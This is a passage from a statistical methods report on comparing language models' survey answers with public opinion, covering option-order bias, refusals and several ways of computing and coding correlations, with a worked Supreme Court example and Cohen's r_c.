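Order effects remain, but they are generally weaker in larger models. Rupprecht and colleagues reversed the list of options and found that all nine models chose the option originally listed first more often when it came last. The increase ranged from 5% to more than twentyfold. The reversal left the answer distribution unchanged on 69% of the questions for Gemini 1.5 Pro and on none for Llama 3.2 1B. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), flipping the scale moved the average answer of a small model, Phi-3-mini, by about 0.20 on a scale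 from 0 to 1. Labels can also matter. *RBCorr* (2026) reports that several newer open models are biased towards "No" on yes-or-no questions, though the larger versions are less so.

These biases differ in direction, so researchers can't subtract a standard correction, but they can balance the order of the options. With two options, they should collect half the replies in each order. With an ordered scale, such as one from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", they should collect half with the scale reversed. With unordered options, rotating the list puts each option in every position once.

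A model's measured answers can change with the style of the prompt and the labels on the options. Shen and colleagues put 206 World Values Survey questions to models with 3 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They measured the answers in three ways: from token probabilities, from ten written replies per prompt, and from the probability of the whole text of each option, such as "A. Strongly agree". They varied the style of the prompt, reversed the option labels and replaced the letters with other symbols. All three methods gave unstable results, though the whole-text method changed least. Larger models were more stable than smaller ones, and models that were sensitive to the style of the prompt were usually sensitive to the labels too.

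Many models have one token for "A" and another for "A" with a space in front. The same study found that, for some models, switching between the two when reading token probabilities changed the top answer on more than half the questions.

Shen and colleagues also checked whether survey answers predicted how models rated actions in everyday situations. In one situation, a person could take in a spouse's elderly parents or look for an assisted living facility nearby. The correlation between survey answers and ratings was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. Careful collection makes the survey answers more reliable, but on this evidence they would still be poor predictors of a model's choices elsewhere.

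Varying the prompts can also elicit answers that a fixed prompt does not. Jang and colleagues randomly changed the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the place in the prompt where they described the respondent. The average distance from the human answers fell from 0.46 to 0.36. The gaps between simulated Democrats and Republicans also correlated more strongly with the real gaps, with r rising from 0.57 to 0.68. Changing only spaces, punctuation and opening words had almost no effect.

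### Refusals and unreadable replies

Models sometimes decline to answer or write something that fits none of the options. These failures can be rare overall but concentrated in a few questions. In Rupprecht and colleagues' study, 96% of replies were usable on average, but on questions about elections, Qwen2.5-7B answered "don't know" or gave an invalid reply 91% of the time. In Didenko and colleagues' study, only 1.8% of the English replies were unusable, yet four of the 20 models gave no usable reply to between 5 and 11 scenarios.

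If 15 of 30 replies support a policy, 3 oppose it and 12 are refusals, dropping the refusals gives a support share of 83%. Shen and colleagues instead divide each invalid reply equally among the options, which would give 70%. Dropping refusals assumes that the missing answers would have split like the others, while dividing them assumes an even split and pulls the share towards 50%. Neither assumption is clearly right, so researchers should report the number of refusals for each question and calculate r both ways. If a question has almost no usable replies, it is better to exclude it and report the exclusion.

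Software that extracts answers from replies can also make mistakes. Rupprecht and colleagues checked theirs against a random sample of replies that they labelled by hand. A text-matching rule extracted every answer in the sample correctly, while language models extracted between 77% and 97.5% correctly.

### How these faults affect r

Random error in the shares usually pulls r towards zero, although chance can push r up in any one study. Suppose a model's true support shares have a standard deviation of 20 points across questions, and their true correlation with the public's is 0.80. A random error of 9 points in each share would reduce the expected r to about 0.73, and an error of 20 points would reduce it to about 0.57. Researchers can correct for this if they know how large the error is.

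A constant bias towards one answer letter can raise r, lower it or leave it unchanged. Suppose the model in the invented-town example from the start of the report adds 10 points to whichever option is labelled A. The shares below are in the original order: school day, cars, airport, trees.

| Proposals on which "support" is option A | Model's support shares | r with residents |
|---|---|---|
| No letter bias | 10, 60, 40, 90 | 0.90 |
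| All four | 20, 70, 50, 100 | 0.90 |
| Airport and trees (the most popular) | 0, 50, 50, 100 | 0.98 |
| School day and cars (the least popular) | 20, 70, 30, 80 | 0.71 |

If "support" is always option A, a constant bias toward A adds the same amount to the share of support on every question and doesn't affect r. If the letter varies, the bias raises r when "support" is usually option A on popular proposals, and lowers it when "support" is usually option A on unpopular ones. Collecting more replies per prompt doesn't remove the bias, because it is the same in every reply. Using both orders equally often cancels it. A model that always picks A would then show 50% support on every question, which at least makes the problem visible.

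If a model always gives its most likely answer, its shares are all 0 or 100. In the town, the model's shares would become 0, 100, 0 and 100, and r would fall from 0.90 to 0.55. The drop is not always this large. *Beyond Averages* (2026) compared models with shoppers choosing between brands under different promotions. Several models' choices correlated above 0.85 with the human pattern, even though their answers varied far less than people's. A high r is therefore not evidence that a model reproduces the disagreement within a population.

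Refusals, "don't know" answers and an outdated survey can also move r in either direction, because they affect some questions more than others.

### Checklist

- Use the survey's weights, and report its date and the effective size of each group.
- Apply the same rule for "don't know" to people and models.
- Use replies or token probabilities for a model's own answers, and stated percentages for its forecasts.
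- Sample at a temperature of 1.
- Write several differently worded prompts before adding more repeats of each.
- Balance the order of the options on every question.
- Count refusals and unreadable replies by question, and check a sample of the extracted answers by hand.
- Estimate the error of the model's shares from the differences between prompts as well as from the number of replies.

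## Correlating within questions, across questions or over all answers

Xu and colleagues define alignment using the phrase "averaged across questions", which can describe at least three calculations. The within-question correlation is the average of the r values computed over each question's options. The across-question correlation is a single r computed over the questions, using one number per question from each entity. The pooled correlation is a single r computed over every answer share from every question, with the two entities' shares paired by answer option.

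The three methods can give very different correlations. The table below applies them to the invented town from the start of the report, where the residents' support shares were 30, 50, 60 and 80 and the model's were 10, 60, 40 and 90. The last column halves the model's support shares, so that the model opposes all four proposals.

| Calculation | Original model | Model with halved support |
|---|---|---|
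| Across-question | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Pooled | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| Within-question | 0.33 | −0.33 |

Researchers who check automatic ratings of text against human ratings face the same choice. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, ranked 32 automatic rating methods by their correlation with human ratings. Changing how the scores were grouped affected the ranking more than replacing Pearson's r with a rank correlation did. They also complain that some papers never state which grouping they used. Gao and colleagues call the pooled version "global" and the within-question version "input level", while *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) calls them "no-grouping" and "group-by-item".

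### Within-question correlation

Suppose question i has n options. Write xᵢⱼ for the people's share on option j and yᵢⱼ for the model's. The shares add up to 1, so their average is always 1/n, and the formula for r becomes

rᵢ = Σⱼ(xᵢⱼ − 1/n)(yᵢⱼ − 1/n) / √[ Σⱼ(xᵢⱼ − 1/n)² × Σⱼ(yᵢⱼ − 1/n)² ]

The within-question correlation for the whole survey is the average of rᵢ over the questions. Because each option would get a share of 1/n if the answers were spread evenly, rᵢ measures whether people and the model depart from an even spread in the same pattern, regardless of how far each departs. If people split 34, 33 and 33 over three options and the model splits 90, 5 and 5, r is exactly 1. If one person in a hundred then switches, so that people split 33, 34 and 33, r drops to −0.5.

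Correlating within questions doesn't require deciding which option counts as support, and the options don't need a natural order. But it works badly when there are few options.

On a question with two options, let x be the share of people who choose the first option and y the model's share for it. The deviations from an even split are x − ½ and ½ − x for people, and y − ½ and ½ − y for the model. The numerator of r is therefore 2(x − ½)(y − ½), and the denominator is its absolute value. So r is +1 if the two majorities favour the same option and −1 if they favour different ones, whether the majorities are 51% or 99%. If either side is evenly split, r is undefined.

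If the majorities agree on a fraction p of the questions, the average is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. In the town, the majority answers of the residents and the model match on the longer school day (both against) and the trees (both for), but differ on the airport. The residents are evenly split on cars, so that question drops out. That leaves agreement on two of three questions, so the average is 0.33. A researcher who wants to know how often majorities agree should report p itself, which is easier to understand.

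With three options, r can take any value from −1 to 1, but values near either end are common even when the model's answers are unrelated to people's. The three shares' departures from their average of one third add up to zero, so two determine the third, and an arrow on a flat sheet of paper can represent all three. The correlation r is the cosine of the angle between the people's arrow and the model's. If the arrows point in unrelated directions, every angle is equally likely. The cosine changes slowly near 0 and 180 degrees, so a wide range of angles gives an r close to 1 or −1.

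The documentation of SciPy, a widely used programming library for scientific calculations, gives the general formula. For two unrelated lists of n numbers from normal distributions, the probability density of r is

f(r) = (1 − r²)^(n/2 − 2) / B(½, n/2 − 1)

where B is the beta function, which here makes the total probability equal 1. When n is 3, the exponent is −½ and the curve is highest at the two ends. When n is 4, the exponent is 0 and the curve is flat, so an r of 0.9 is as likely as an r of 0. The curve has its peak at 0 only when n is 5 or more.

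| Options | Chance that unrelated answers give r beyond ±0.5 | Chance of r beyond ±0.9 | r needed for significance at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 29% | ±0.997 |
| 4 | 50% | 10% | ±0.950 |
| 5 | 39% | 4% | ±0.878 |
| 10 | 14% | 0.04% | ±0.632 |

Answer shares don't follow normal distributions, so these figures are only a rough guide. Human and model answers may also share patterns unrelated to the question. For example, if "don't know" is rare in both, r will tend to be positive regardless of how the other answers are distributed.

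Longer lists of options don't help much if the model always gives the same answer to a question, as many chat models do. Suppose 70% of people choose one of four options and 10% choose each of the others. If the model always picks the popular option, r is 1. If it always picks one of the others, r is −0.33. The average r over many such questions again depends only on how often the model picks the most popular answer.

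### Many unreliable values, one reliable average

An r computed over three options is almost uninformative about a single question, but the average over thousands of questions can still be informative. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, collected 3,202 four-option exam questions in six subjects, each answered by at least 50 students. To test whether language models favor the same wrong answers as students, they correlated the share of students choosing each of a question's three wrong options with the probabilities that a model gave those options.

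They left out the right answer because both students and models often choose it, which would raise r even if their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose 60% of students choose the right answer and 20%, 12% and 8% choose the wrong ones, while a model gives the same options probabilities of 90%, 2%, 3% and 5%. The model ranks the wrong answers in the opposite order from the students, so r is −0.93 over those three options, but it is 0.97 over all four.

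When the models saw all the options and chose a letter, the correlations for the five models in the main comparison were between 0.28 and 0.37. The formula gives one r per question but the paper reports one figure per model, so the figures are presumably averages over questions, though Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk don't say so.

If the figures are averages over questions, chance can't explain them. For unrelated lists of three numbers, r has a standard deviation of about 0.71. The average over 3,202 independent questions would have a standard error of 0.71/√3,202, or about 0.0125. Even the lowest figure, 0.283, is more than 20 standard errors above zero.

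A second comparison in the study supports this. When the models answered wrongly, they chose the students' most common wrong answer between 49% and 59% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from choosing among the wrong options at random.

Part of the agreement could come from the option letters. If students and models both favour B when unsure, their mistakes will correlate without any shared misconception. The researchers also measured the probability a model gave to the text of each option, without letters or the other options. The correlations fell to between 0.13 and 0.18, which is still far above chance. The researchers suggest that the lettered format works better because students also compare the options side by side, but a shared preference for certain letters would produce the same gap. They could test for this by pairing the students' answers to each question with a model's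 answers to a different one, keeping the letters in place. Any correlation that remained would not come from the content.

An average correlation of 0.30 could mean that the model matches students weakly on every question, or that it matches them almost perfectly on 65% of the questions and gets the order of the answers almost exactly backwards on the other 35%. Researchers who use the within-question version should therefore show how the individual correlations are distributed.

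### Across-question correlation

With two options, the across-question version is the calculation from the start of the report, applied to the support shares.

When a question has more than two options, the researcher has to reduce its distribution to one number. Kim and Baek did this for 209 World Values Survey questions with three, five, seven or nine options. To put every question on the same scale, they gave its n options evenly spaced scores s₁ to sₙ from −1 to 1. They then calculated the mean score, Σₖ sₖpₖ, where pₖ is the share of answers on option k. If 50% of people say the death penalty is never justifiable, 30% are neutral and 20% say it is justifiable, the mean score is −0.5 + 0 + 0.2, or −0.3.

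The mean score hides disagreement. A population split evenly between "never justifiable" and "justifiable" scores 0, and so does a model that is always neutral. The mean score also requires options with a natural order. A few of Kim and Baek's questions asked what was most important, with answers such as a stable economy and the fight against crime. Scores from −1 to 1 have no meaning for such answers, and listing the answers in a different order would change the result.

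For unordered options, a researcher can use the share of answers that went to a single option instead. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) studied whether language models can judge the ordinary meaning of legal language. People had answered "yes", "no" or "can't decide" when asked whether a term covered a given situation, with about 30 judgements for each of 138 items. The study compared the share of "yes" answers to each item with a measure based on the model's token probabilities.

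Each question counts as one point, but some points affect r much more than others. If people's support for four proposals is 45%, 55%, 45% and 55% and a model's is 45%, 45%, 55% and 55%, the correlation is zero. Adding a fifth proposal that only 5% of people and 5% of the model's answers support raises it to 0.94. Both sides agree that the fifth proposal is bad, but 0.94 does not show close agreement over the whole survey. A scatter plot makes the fifth point's effect obvious.

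The across-question version has one more weakness, which is that r can change when the researcher counts a different option as support.

### Pooled correlation

The pooled version treats every share as a separate data point. If x̄ and ȳ are the averages of all the shares in the two lists, then

r = Σᵢⱼ(xᵢⱼ − x̄)(yᵢⱼ − ȳ) / √[ Σᵢⱼ(xᵢⱼ − x̄)² × Σᵢⱼ(yᵢⱼ − ȳ)² ]

where the sums cover every option of every question. The formula causes trouble when questions have different numbers of options. Shares average 50% on a two-option question but only 20% on a five-option question, and this is true of people and models alike. Both lists therefore tend to have high numbers in the same places, whatever the opinions are.

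In the following invented example, the residents and the model disagree as much as they can about the order of the options.

| Question | Residents' shares | Model's shares | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 60, 40 | 40, 60 | −1 |
| Five options | 30, 25, 20, 15, 10 | 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 | −1 |
| All seven shares pooled | | | +0.48 |

The average share is 200/7, or about 28.6%. On the two-option question, all the model and human shares are above this average, so the products of their deviations from it are positive, and these outweigh all the other products. Subtracting 1/n from each share before pooling, where n is the question's number of options, removes this effect, and r becomes −1. Researchers who pool questions with different numbers of options should always make this subtraction.

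When every question has the same number of options, the average share is 1/n throughout and no adjustment is necessary. The pooled correlation then combines the within-question values:

r = Σᵢ dᵢeᵢrᵢ / √( Σᵢ dᵢ² × Σᵢ eᵢ² )

Here dᵢ is the square root of Σⱼ(xᵢⱼ − 1/n)², which measures how far the people's answers to question i are from an even spread, and eᵢ is the same for the model. Questions count for more when both the people's and the model's answers are lopsided. In the town, the question about trees has 12 times the weight of the one about the airport. The question about cars has zero weight, so it no longer causes an error. Giving close questions little weight is sensible because sampling error could easily reverse the majority.

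With two options, the pooled version compares each support share with 50%, whereas the across-question version compares it with the model's or human group's own average. This explains the last column of the first table. A model that opposes everything can still have an across-question r of 0.90, but its pooled r falls to 0.21 because its support shares for the airport and the trees are on the opposite side of 50% from the human shares.

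Pooling both shares of a two-option question also counts the same information twice. A standard significance test would treat 32 such questions as 64 independent points and make the result look more certain than it is.

Gao and colleagues compared 12 calculations on how well each could tell two rating methods apart and how consistently it ranked the methods when they split the data in half. Pooled Pearson's r came first on both tests, with the within-question version close behind on consistency (0.774 against 0.768, where 1 would be perfect). But their data were quality ratings, and a 4 out of 5 means much the same for one text as for another. Answer shares are harder to compare across questions, because 40% is low on a two-option question and high on a ten-option one. Their result is therefore a weak reason to pool survey answers.

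Pooling can also make the result depend mostly on a few large numbers. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compares people with models on differences in ten value scores under eight conditions. It uses cosine similarity, which is Pearson's r without subtracting the averages. For each model, the paper reports one cosine over all 80 numbers. It warns that this cosine is sensitive to the largest differences and does not match the average of the eight separate cosines.

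### Averages, weights and missing values

Statisticians often average correlations with a method introduced by Ronald Fisher. They convert each r to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

then average the z values and convert the result back with r = (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1). The reason is that r from a small sample tends to be slightly too close to zero. Gorsuch and Lehmann (2010), in *Correlation Coefficients*, measured the size of this error by simulating 5,000 samples for each of several sample sizes. With a true correlation of 0.5 and 20 observations per sample, the plain average of r was 0.490 and the average through z was 0.512. With 100 observations, both were within 0.003 of the truth. For a set of across-question correlations, such as one from each of several runs of the same model, the choice barely matters if the survey has 30 or more questions.

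For within-question correlations, it matters a great deal whether r is averaged directly or through Fisher's z. Because z is infinite when r is 1 or −1, and every defined r on a two-option question is one of these values, averaging through z can't be used for such questions. With three or four options it may work, but a few extreme values can dominate the average. For example, the plain average of 0 and 0.999 is 0.50, whereas the average through z is 0.96. Unrelated answers to a three-option question give an r beyond ±0.999 about 3% of the time, so a long survey would contain many such values.

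Strube (1988), in *Averaging Correlation Coefficients*, found that averaging with Fisher's z works better than the plain average when the correlations differ from one another, but that the two methods have errors of similar size when there are many correlations. Because there are many within-question correlations, z offers little benefit even where it works, and the plain average is the better choice.

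Giving more weight to more precise studies, a common practice when combining results, is unwise for correlations because the estimated standard error of r gets smaller as r gets further from zero. Strong correlations therefore receive extra weight simply for being strong. Stanley, Doucouliagos and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting bias in the meta-analysis of correlations*, showed that such averages are biased even under ideal conditions, and that converting r to z often greatly reduces the bias without removing it.

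Weighting questions by topic makes more sense than counting every question equally. If a survey has 20 questions on abortion and two on taxes, any of the three calculations will mostly reflect answers about abortion. Researchers can average the within-question values for each topic and then average the topics. For an across-question r, they can weight the questions or choose a more balanced set.

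Studies also need a rule for undefined correlations. Within a two-option question, the correlation is undefined if either the human or the model answers split exactly in half. This is rare for public opinion but common for a model's answers. If a model has a 50% chance of supporting a policy, 30 independent replies will split 15 to 15 about 14% of the time.

For a constant list, SciPy issues a warning and returns "not a number" in place of r. Some averaging functions then fail, and others silently skip the value. Skipping is reasonable if the researcher reports how many questions are missing. Counting an undefined value as 0 is also defensible, since an even split is halfway between the two majorities, but it changes the within-question average, which in the town example would be 0.25 instead of 0.33.

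### Which version the Supreme Court study used

Xu and colleagues probably computed one r over the 32 cases, the across-question version. They don't state this, but the significance levels they report suggest it. They describe the correlations of 0.63 and 0.57 between the OLMo models and Dolma as significant at the 0.001 level, but give only the 0.05 level for Llama 3 70B's correlation of 0.53 with RedPajama.

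The smallest r that is significant depends on the number of data points.

| Data points | r needed at the 0.05 level | r needed at the 0.001 level |
|---|---|---|
| 32 (one share per case) | 0.349 | 0.554 |
| 64 (both shares per case) | 0.246 | 0.402 |

With 32 points, the threshold for significance at the 0.001 level is a correlation between 0.53 and 0.57, which is where the reported levels change. With 64 points, both 0.53 and Llama's 0.48 with Democrats would easily have been significant at that level.

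This is good evidence, but not proof, against a pooled calculation with a standard test. A result significant at the 0.001 level is also significant at the 0.05 level, so the description of Llama's correlations could just be loosely worded.

The within-question version is unlikely for other reasons. With two options, r is always 1 or −1 when it is defined, so the average would only reflect how often the majorities agree. Over 32 cases, that average could be 0.5625 or 0.625, but it couldn't round to 0.57 unless at least four cases were undefined. The standard significance test would also be useless, because SciPy gives a p-value of 1 for every r computed from two points. Finally, the paper reports public support for one ruling, on whether third parties may collect ballots, as 50.0%, so the within-question r for that case would depend on a decimal place that the paper doesn't print.

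"Averaged across questions" could also mean averaging first and correlating afterwards. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026), a study of automatic ratings for stories, gives separate formulas for averaging correlations and for correlating averages. In the Supreme Court study, correlating averages would leave each entity with two numbers, its average support and its average opposition, so r could again only be 1 or −1.

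The definition could also mean correlating the two tables column by column, with one r for the support shares over the 32 cases and another for the opposition shares. Opposition is always 1 minus support, so every deviation from the mean changes sign in both tables. The two correlations are therefore identical, and their average equals the across-question correlation. This would explain why the definition mentions an average and the poster does not.

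## How the result depends on which answer counts as support

The across-question correlation depends on which option is coded as support on each question. Xu and colleagues always count agreement with the court's ruling as support. Some rulings are liberal and others conservative, so a high support share can indicate either a liberal or a conservative opinion, depending on the case. Coding support differently can change r completely, even though the answers stay the same.

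### Eight cases, three codings

The table below covers eight of the 32 cases, with party figures that Xu and colleagues list. The last two columns show the percentage of each party that took the conservative side. This percentage is the party's support for the ruling if the ruling was conservative, and 100 minus that support if it was liberal.

| Case and issue | Ruling | Republicans for the ruling | Democrats for the ruling | Republicans for the conservative side | Democrats for the conservative side |
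|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Diocese of Brooklyn* (worship during COVID-19) | Conservative | 77.4 | 29.0 | 77.4 | 29.0 |
| *Bostock* (firing gay employees) | Liberal | 74.6 | 90.4 | 25.4 | 9.6 |
| *DHS v. Regents* (immigrants who arrived as children) | Liberal | 30.4 | 85.5 | 69.6 | 14.5 |
| *Trump v. Vance* (the president's tax records) | Liberal | 28.0 | 85.5 | 72.0 | 14.5 |
| *Ricci* (race and promotion at work) | Conservative | 95.7 | 81.8 | 95.7 | 81.8 |
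| *Gonzales v. Carhart* (late abortion) | Conservative | 78.6 | 37.8 | 78.6 | 37.8 |
| *Jones v. Mississippi* (life sentences for minors) | Conservative | 36.0 | 22.0 | 36.0 | 22.0 |
| *Hamdan* (trials at Guantánamo Bay) | Liberal | 9.6 | 53.2 | 90.4 | 46.8 |

The calculation would be the same if one of the two parties were a language model.

Start with support for the ruling. The Republican average is 53.8 and the Democratic average is 60.7. Multiplying the deviations from these averages case by case and adding up the products gives −14.0. The squared deviations add up to 6,843.9 for Republicans and 5,640.6 for Democrats, so

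r = −14.0 / √(6,843.9 × 5,640.6) = −0.002

On this coding, the two parties' opinions appear to have nothing to do with each other.

With support for the conservative side, the averages become 68.1 and 32.0. The products add up to 2,920.5 and the squared deviations to 4,326.9 and 3,956.0, which gives

r = 2,920.5 / √(4,326.9 × 3,956.0) = 0.71

A third option is to count the side that most of the public took. Six of the eight rulings had majority support in the full sample; the exceptions were *Jones* (29.4%) and *Hamdan* (30.4%). Reversing only those two gives an r of −0.46.

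| "Support" means | Republican average | Democratic average | Across-question r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the ruling | 53.8 | 60.7 | 0.00 |
| Taking the conservative side | 68.1 | 32.0 | 0.71 |
| Taking the side of the public's majority | 67.4 | 66.9 | −0.46 |

Each of these codings is easy to describe and sounds reasonable, but a reader who saw only one of the three correlations could conclude that the parties are unrelated, similar or opposed, depending on which one it was. Eight two-option questions allow 256 codings. Reversing every question at once doesn't change r, so the codings can produce at most 128 different values. With 32 questions, the maximum is over two billion.

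The other two calculations give the same answer for every coding. The pooled correlation uses deviations from 50%, and reversing a case changes the sign of both parties' deviations, which leaves their product unchanged. The products add up to 308.7 and the two parties' squares to 6,958.7 and 6,548.0, so the pooled r is 0.05. The within-question correlation averages (3 − 5)/8, or −0.25, because the party majorities agree on *Bostock*, *Ricci* and *Jones* and disagree on the other five cases.

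### Why the coding changes r

The across-question r measures deviations from each party's own average, and reversing some of the questions changes those averages. The top half of the formula can be split into two parts:

Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) = Σ(xᵢ − 50)(yᵢ − 50) − n(x̄ − 50)(ȳ − 50)

The first part is the pooled numerator, 308.7, for every coding, so only the second part changes. With support for the ruling, the averages are 3.7875 and 10.65 points above 50, so the second part is 8 × 3.7875 × 10.65, or 322.7. Subtracting it leaves −14.0. With support for the conservative side, the Republican average is 18.1375 points above 50 and the Democratic average is 18 points below, so the second part is −2,611.8. Subtracting it gives 2,920.5. The denominator also shrinks, because the shares are less spread out around their averages.

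Nearly all of the 0.71 therefore comes from removing the difference between the parties' averages. On the conservative coding, Republicans and Democrats differ by 36 points on average, and r ignores this gap. The parties still share a pattern across cases, since both were most conservative on *Ricci* and well below their own averages on *Bostock* and *Jones*. The 0.71 correctly describes this pattern but is a poor measure of overall agreement between the parties.

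The correlation between a model and its training text also depends on which answer counts as support. Suppose a model and a corpus both give the liberal side 80% on every case. If support means agreeing with the ruling, both show 80% support for liberal rulings and 20% for conservative ones, so r is 1. If support means choosing the conservative side, both show 20% support on every case, so r is undefined. The correlation of 0.63 between OLMo-instruct and its training text could therefore reflect a shared general lean, similar opinions on particular issues, or both. Xu and colleagues report correlations for only one definition of support, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

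Replacing Pearson's r with a rank correlation doesn't stop the result from depending on which answer counts as support. In the eight cases, Spearman's correlation is −0.20 when support means support for the ruling and 0.92 when it means support for the conservative side, an even larger change than with Pearson's r.

### Cohen's coefficient

Psychologists ran into this problem when comparing personality profiles. A questionnaire can score a person on extraversion or on introversion. The choice is often arbitrary, but it affects the correlation between two people's profiles. Budescu (1980), in *Some New Measures of Profile Dissimilarity*, called this dependence a clear weakness of correlational measures. He pointed to r_c, a coefficient the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1969, which does not change when a scale is reversed.

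Cohen's coefficient replaces the two averages in Pearson's formula with a fixed reference point, c:

r_c = Σ(xᵢ − c)(yᵢ − c) / √[ Σ(xᵢ − c)² × Σ(yᵢ − c)² ]

Adding each score's mirror image, 2c − x, to the list and then computing an ordinary Pearson's r gives the same number. A score and its mirror image average to c, so the longer list does too. Each product and square of deviations from c then appears twice, which doubles both the numerator and the denominator of r and leaves r unchanged.

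For support shares in percent, c is 50 and the mirror image of a support share is the opposition share. The pooled correlation uses both shares, so for two-option questions r_c equals the pooled r, which is 0.05 in the eight cases.

Zegers, in *Coefficients for Interrater Agreement* (1991), shows how a fixed reference point can change the result. Two teachers grade the same three papers from 1 to 10, where 6 is a pass. One gives 7, 8 and 9, and the other gives 2, 3 and 4. Pearson's r is 1, although the first teacher passes every paper and the second fails them all. With a reference point of 5.5, r_c is −0.81. Zegers advises deciding first which information in the scores matters for the purpose, then choosing a coefficient that ignores the rest. If the grades only determine who gets first, second and third prize, the teachers agree completely and −0.81 would be misleading.

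Zegers also warns that a positive value on a coefficient of this type may be no higher than chance. He defines the chance value as the average over all possible pairings of the two lists' scores. This is always 0 for Pearson's r, but for r_c it depends on how far the two averages are from c. In the eight cases, the chance value is 0.05 when answers are coded as support for the ruling, the same as the actual r_c, and −0.39 when they are coded as support for the conservative side. The coding therefore changes the chance value but not r_c. Another way to calculate the chance value is to reverse one party's answers at random on each question, which gives an average r_c of exactly 0 for any coding.

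In *A Comparison of Measures for Assessing Profile Similarity in Dyads*, Carlier, Karch and colleagues (2024) narrowed 88 similarity measures to 43 and grouped those that behaved alike on five sets of emotion ratings. Cohen's r_c was in the same group as cosine similarity, as expected, because r_c is the cosine similarity of the deviations from c. Pearson's r behaved like different groups of measures in different datasets, and the researchers recommend avoiding it. They suggest more robust correlations such as Spearman's, but that advice is for scales with a settled direction. For survey questions with an arbitrary coding, r_c is the better replacement.

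The R package psych has a function for Cohen's coefficient, r_c, described in R Documentation's *Matrix and profile congruences and distances*. Another R function, in funfield-lab's *ccor* (2023), has a listed default midpoint of 3, for a scale from 1 to 5, but the description of that setting gives the default as 0. Neither value is right for percentages, so a researcher needs to enter 50. Subtracting 50 from every share and then using an ordinary correlation function does not give r_c, because that function also subtracts the average.

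### Correlations with the court

The court's support share, the fraction of justices in the majority, is above one half whichever side won. When all nine justices take part, it can only be 56%, 67%, 78%, 89% or 100%. It measures how united the justices were, but not whether they ruled for the liberal or the conservative side.

Correlation with the court across questions therefore measures whether a group supports rulings more when the justices are more united. Suppose one group gives 90% support to every 5–4 ruling and 60% to every unanimous one. A majority of the group agrees with the court on every ruling, but r is −1. If a second group gives 10% support to the 5–4 rulings and 40% to the unanimous ones, a majority disagrees with the court on every ruling, but r is 1.

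The eight cases show a milder version of this. The justices split 5–4 in *Diocese of Brooklyn*, *Regents*, *Ricci* and *Gonzales*, 6–3 in *Bostock* and *Jones*, 5–3 in *Hamdan* and 7–2 in *Vance*.

| Calculation | Court and Republicans | Court and Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Across-question r, support for the ruling | −0.48 | 0.25 |
| Across-question r, support for the conservative side | 0.02 | 0.37 |
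| r_c | −0.14 | 0.44 |

Almost half of the numerator of the −0.48 correlation between the court and Republicans comes from *Vance*, where the justices were most united and only 28% of Republicans agreed with them. If support is instead defined as taking the conservative side, the share of justices in support ranges from 22% to 67% across cases and the correlation with Republicans disappears. The finding that the T0 model correlated more strongly with the public than with the court is hard to interpret for the same reason. It means that T0's support for rulings followed their popularity more closely than it followed the justices' unity.

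Jessee and colleagues, who created the survey, avoided this problem by adding the court to their left-right model as an extra voter that always takes the winning side. The court's support for the ruling is then 100% in every case, which would make r undefined, but the model can still place the court. The slope β for a case is positive if conservatives are more likely to support the ruling and negative if liberals are, so the court's position depends on which kinds of rulings it supports.

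Reversing a case turns the probability Φ(βx − α) into 1 − Φ(βx − α), which equals Φ(−βx + α). The slope β and α change sign, and each voter's position, x, stays the same. Jessee and colleagues therefore did not need to label any answer liberal or conservative before fitting the model. But their method uses individual answers rather than group shares, and it assumes that a single left-right scale describes opinions on all the cases, which Pearson's r does not assume.

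### Rating scales

Coding a rating scale means choosing which end gets the high numbers. Wake Forest University's *Reverse scoring* (2018) gives the example of a self-esteem questionnaire with the statement "I dislike myself", answered from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Agreement indicates low self-esteem, so researchers reverse the score (x becomes 6 − x) before combining it with the other scores.

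Reverse scoring works when all the questions measure one thing, such as self-esteem. But an opinion survey may cover taxes, religion and whether most people can be trusted, and there may be no way to score it so that a high score means the same thing on every question. In that case, r_c can be computed from the average score on each question, with c set to the midpoint of the scale, which is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. If the scales have different lengths, converting them all to run from −1 to 1, as Kim and Baek did, makes c equal 0 for every question.

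However, r_c is useful only if the midpoint of the scale is meaningful. On a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", the midpoint separates the two sides. It means much less on a scale from "not at all important" to "very important", because people rate most things on such lists as important. Suppose people's average scores for family, work, friends and leisure are 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1, and a model's are 0.6, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. The model ranks the four in the opposite order, so Pearson's r is −1, but r_c is 0.96 because all eight scores are well above the midpoint. Here r_c is misleading, and r has no coding problem because all four questions already run from unimportant to important.

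Reversing a scale does not change the within-question or pooled correlation of the answer shares, because each option keeps the same human and model shares when the order changes.

### Unordered options

When the options have no order, the across-question version requires choosing a target option for each question. Ten questions with four options each allow 4¹⁰, or about a million, sets of targets, compared with 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, when each has two options. Xu and colleagues write that correlation coefficients "immediately generalize" to multiple-choice questions, which is true of the within-question and pooled versions but not of the across-question version they probably used.

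Taking the most popular answer to each question as the target bases the coding on the answers under comparison, as happened with the −0.46 in the eight cases. Both parties tend to score high on positions that the public favours, so this rule moves much of their agreement into their averages, which do not affect r. For unordered options, the pooled correlation with the 1/n adjustment is better because it needs no target.

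### Choosing a coding

The right coding depends on what the researcher wants to know. If they want to know whether a model and the public accept the same rulings, support should mean agreement with the ruling. The same coding suits any list of real proposals, such as ballot measures.

The conservative answer should count as support if the question is whether a model is more conservative on the same issues as the public. The two averages should be reported with r, because they show the general lean that r leaves out. For the two parties, a fair description includes the averages of 68% and 32% as well as the r of 0.71.

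r_c is the better choice when the direction is arbitrary or when the aim is to see whether two entities take the same side.

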